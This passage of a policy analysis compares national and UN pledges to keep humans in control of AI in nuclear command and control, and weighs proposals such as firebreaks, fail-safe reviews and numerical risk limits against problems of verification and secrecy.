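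The Trump administration's 2026 pledge keeps most of the Biden administration's wording, which suggests that the principle of human control has support in both parties. However, it leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to". This may make the pledge wider, since it no longer exempts minor actions, or weaker, since having one person anywhere in the process might satisfy it.

In 2012 the Pentagon defined a weapon as having a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorize the specific targets. The human is "on the loop" if the operator can stop the weapon but does not have to approve its actions. These definitions suit a weapon that is about to fire, but they are hard to apply to a warning system because it does not attack anything.

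Russia's pledge covers the whole "field of nuclear weapons" but promises only that human judgment will be "decisive", with oversight by the country's "highest military and political leadership", which includes generals as well as politicians. In December 2024 Russia had opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them, though its own terms are no clearer. The same month, according to Su and colleagues, the commander of its missile forces called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", which does not rule it out in the future.

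China's white paper seems to deal mainly with weapons that act without orders. "Ultimate responsibility" is by itself a weak guarantee of human control, because a leader can be responsible for something that a machine decided.

Only Britain promises political control outright. The United States promises to keep a human in the loop for the president's decisions, but it does not promise that the president will make every decision.

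### The General Assembly vote of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nuclear-armed states voted for it, including those that had already promised human control. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

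Mexico had proposed the resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where it passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina and Burundi joined the six nuclear-armed opponents there, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than most of the national pledges. It demands human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole, not only over the decision to launch. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they will maintain that control, and to commit to systems that will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

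In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, the three governments complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated their 2022 pledge. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not more reliable warning of an attack. But a government could have stated that reservation and still voted for the resolution, so the complaint hardly explains a vote against it.

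Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out risks beyond nuclear command systems and ignored differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. It suggests that the opponents did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their behavior.

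The U.S. vote was also part of a wider resistance to international rules on AI. The United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "centralized control over a critical technology." The Assembly adopted the companion resolution 167 to 5, and neither Britain nor France voted against it.

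Some countries without nuclear weapons worry that a promise of human control makes it seem acceptable for humans to use the weapons. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the resolution but stressed that it was not "a license for any use or threat of use." In 2023 officials from such countries questioned a similar promise in an American-led declaration on military AI. The United States wanted wide support and left the promise out, according to Su and colleagues.

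### The treaty conference and the US-China summits of 2026

The American and Russian pledges of May 2026 appeared in national reports for a conference to review the Nonproliferation Treaty. The conference ended without an agreed outcome, as the two before it had. The Arms Control Association blames the five nuclear-weapon states for removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. With no joint text, the pledges remain national statements that each government can interpret or withdraw as it likes.

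The United Nations held its first meeting devoted to military AI in Geneva from June 15 to 17, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The Arms Control Association considered the exchange inconclusive.

The United States and China made slightly more progress. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions on the technology.

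Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

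This understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it extends to conventional operations, but it is also looser. Bessent did not define "major". He also spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Read literally, his wording would let AI make the decision as long as a person had some part in it. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

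### Four arrangements tested against the pledges

The table applies three of the wordings to four ways of deciding on nuclear use, as if every country had made the same promises. The "decision" column uses the Biden-Xi statement, the next column uses the joint paper of August 2022, and the "political control" column uses Britain's strategy. The results are interpretations, because no government has published its own test.

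| Arrangement | Human control over the "decision" | Human involvement in "informing and executing" | "Human political control" | Time for the person deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predelegation to generals | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Possibly a few minutes |
| Launch on warning | Pass | Pass if people assess the warning | Pass | About seven minutes in a 30-minute attack |
| Perimeter with a duty crew | Pass if the crew can refuse | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown |
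| AI-drafted recommendation that a president approves | Pass | Pass only if people check the draft and the data behind it | Pass | Depends on the crisis |

Predelegation is consistent with a pledge of human control because the commander who receives the authority is human. Eisenhower's instructions would have satisfied the statement by Biden and Xi, even though they let a commander start a nuclear war without asking the president. Britain's wording is harder to satisfy because its strategy promises political control "at all times." Under predelegation, a politician grants the permission, but a general decides whether to use it. A British letter of last resort that told a submarine commander to use his own judgment would raise the same problem.

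The American pledges, which cover only the president's decisions, do not clearly prohibit predelegation either. If the president's advance permission counts as his decision, a general who acts on it is executing that decision. Otherwise, the pledges do not cover the general's choice.

Launch on warning is compatible with these pledges because the president still gives the order. None of the pledges guarantees the president a minimum amount of time to decide, independent advice or a second source of warning data. A government could shorten the decision time and still keep its promise. The United States has claimed that China may be moving toward launch on warning, and a retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. China could adopt this faster and riskier posture without violating what Xi affirmed in 2024.

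Whether Perimeter would meet a pledge of human control depends on whether the crew in the bunker could really refuse to launch, which is unknown. Human control over "executing" the decision is doubtful because the launch order would have bypassed the silo crews, although people in the bunker would have set the process in motion. Political control is doubtful because the leaders would have made a launch possible without ordering one.

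A president can meet a pledge of human control over the "decision" just by approving an AI-drafted recommendation, even if he never learns which options the program left out. The 2022 paper is stricter because it also covers "informing" the decision, but a general who only read the draft and passed it on might count as human involvement.

These results make sense if the pledges are mainly meant to prevent machines from starting a nuclear war. The pledges would rule out a fully automatic system in which software detects an attack, chooses a response and fires, and that restriction is worthwhile. They were never likely to settle whether a politician or a general should decide, because the nuclear-armed states disagree about that and several keep their arrangements secret.

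### Making the pledges operational

The most concrete proposal is a "firebreak", a deliberate gap that software cannot cross without a person. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorize a launch, so that a human has to carry information from one to the other. In July 2026 the association went further and proposed physically disconnecting warning algorithms from launch authority, automatically blocking any step toward nuclear use that a human has not approved, and keeping AI out of the selection of nuclear targets.

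A firebreak would stop a faulty program from sending a launch order, but an officer could still believe a false warning and pass it on. The American system already had people between the sensors and the missiles during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The proposal would therefore mostly preserve an existing safeguard as the military replaces old equipment. This is useful because engineers seeking speed might otherwise remove it. The ban on AI in targeting would change more, since Strategic Command wants software that can help prepare new options within minutes.

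The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, run with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley, is trying to produce a fuller list of such measures. Its researchers plan to test them in exercises based on the American system, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there.

In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own nuclear forces for ways that an accident, a cyberattack or an unauthorized person could cause a launch. Su and colleagues cite a 2022 American review and want future ones to cover failures of AI models. A review needs no treaty or foreign inspectors, and reviewers with security clearances can examine the actual software. But a government will probably keep the most important findings secret, so its rivals would have to trust that it had fixed the problems.

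Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would replace the focus on human involvement with a numerical limit on risk, an idea they borrow from civilian nuclear power. In 1986 American regulators set a goal that a large radioactive release should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Analysts would trace how an error could spread through the command system and estimate how often each safeguard would fail to stop it.

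In an example with invented numbers, software reports a nonexistent attack once a year. Other systems fail to correct the error 1 time in 1,000, officers then miss it 1 time in 100, and a president who receives the false warning launches 1 time in 10. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 1 million a year, ten times the proposed limit. If the officers can see only the software's combined picture and miss half of the errors that reach them, the chance rises to 1 in 20,000 a year, even though the number of humans in the loop is the same.

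This method is good for comparing designs, but the final figure would be very uncertain because no one has enough experience with nuclear crises to know how often a president would believe a false warning. Saltini and Pan accept that the calculation may be impossible, but argue that attempting it would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

Participants at a February 2026 roundtable discussed more modest steps, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). These included special testing for AI in nuclear systems, incident reports, and limits to stop a program approved for maintenance from gradually taking on more sensitive work. One panelist also argued that the delays of ordinary diplomacy can help calm a crisis.

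### Verification, secrecy and military disadvantage

Verification is the most serious difficulty for any agreement between rivals. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what software a warning center runs. Inspectors who read the code could not be sure nobody would change it after they left. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that rules on specific uses of AI would be very hard to verify. But the limit they propose would be no easier to verify, because a rival could not check the estimates behind it.

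Governments also have good reasons for secrecy. An enemy could use a detailed description of a firebreak to work out which person or communications link to attack and so prevent retaliation. The General Assembly recognized this by asking states to share information voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security." But secrecy can also hide a broken promise or a misleading assurance, such as President Johnson's in 1964.

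The third objection is that restraint could put a country at a military disadvantage. If one side uses AI to detect attacks and plan strikes in minutes while the other waits for people to do it, the slower side may fear losing its weapons before it can respond. Saltini and Pan expect countries that feel weaker to accept more risk for this reason.

The objection is much stronger against limits on "informing" than against a ban on machines making the decision. Militaries see advantages in faster warning and planning, but the United States, China, Britain, France and India have promised human control over the decision itself. Congress could turn that part of the American pledge into a firmer rule without giving up much military advantage. In 2023, members of both chambers introduced a bill to prohibit federal spending on using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon.

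Many safeguards are worth adopting even if a rival cheats. A country that keeps a person between its warning software and its missiles, for example, reduces its own risk of starting a war by mistake. This is the best argument for starting with firebreaks and fail-safe reviews instead of waiting for a treaty.

Agreements could also cover conduct that other countries can observe. Su and colleagues suggest modeling them on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for avoiding incidents at sea. A modern version could, for example, restrict the use of drones near nuclear forces. Each side could see whether the other was complying, and neither would have to reveal its code.

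These measures would give a president little extra time. The Arms Control Association therefore also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would be harder to negotiate than another pledge to keep humans in control, and it would face the deterrence objections that have kept launch on warning in place.
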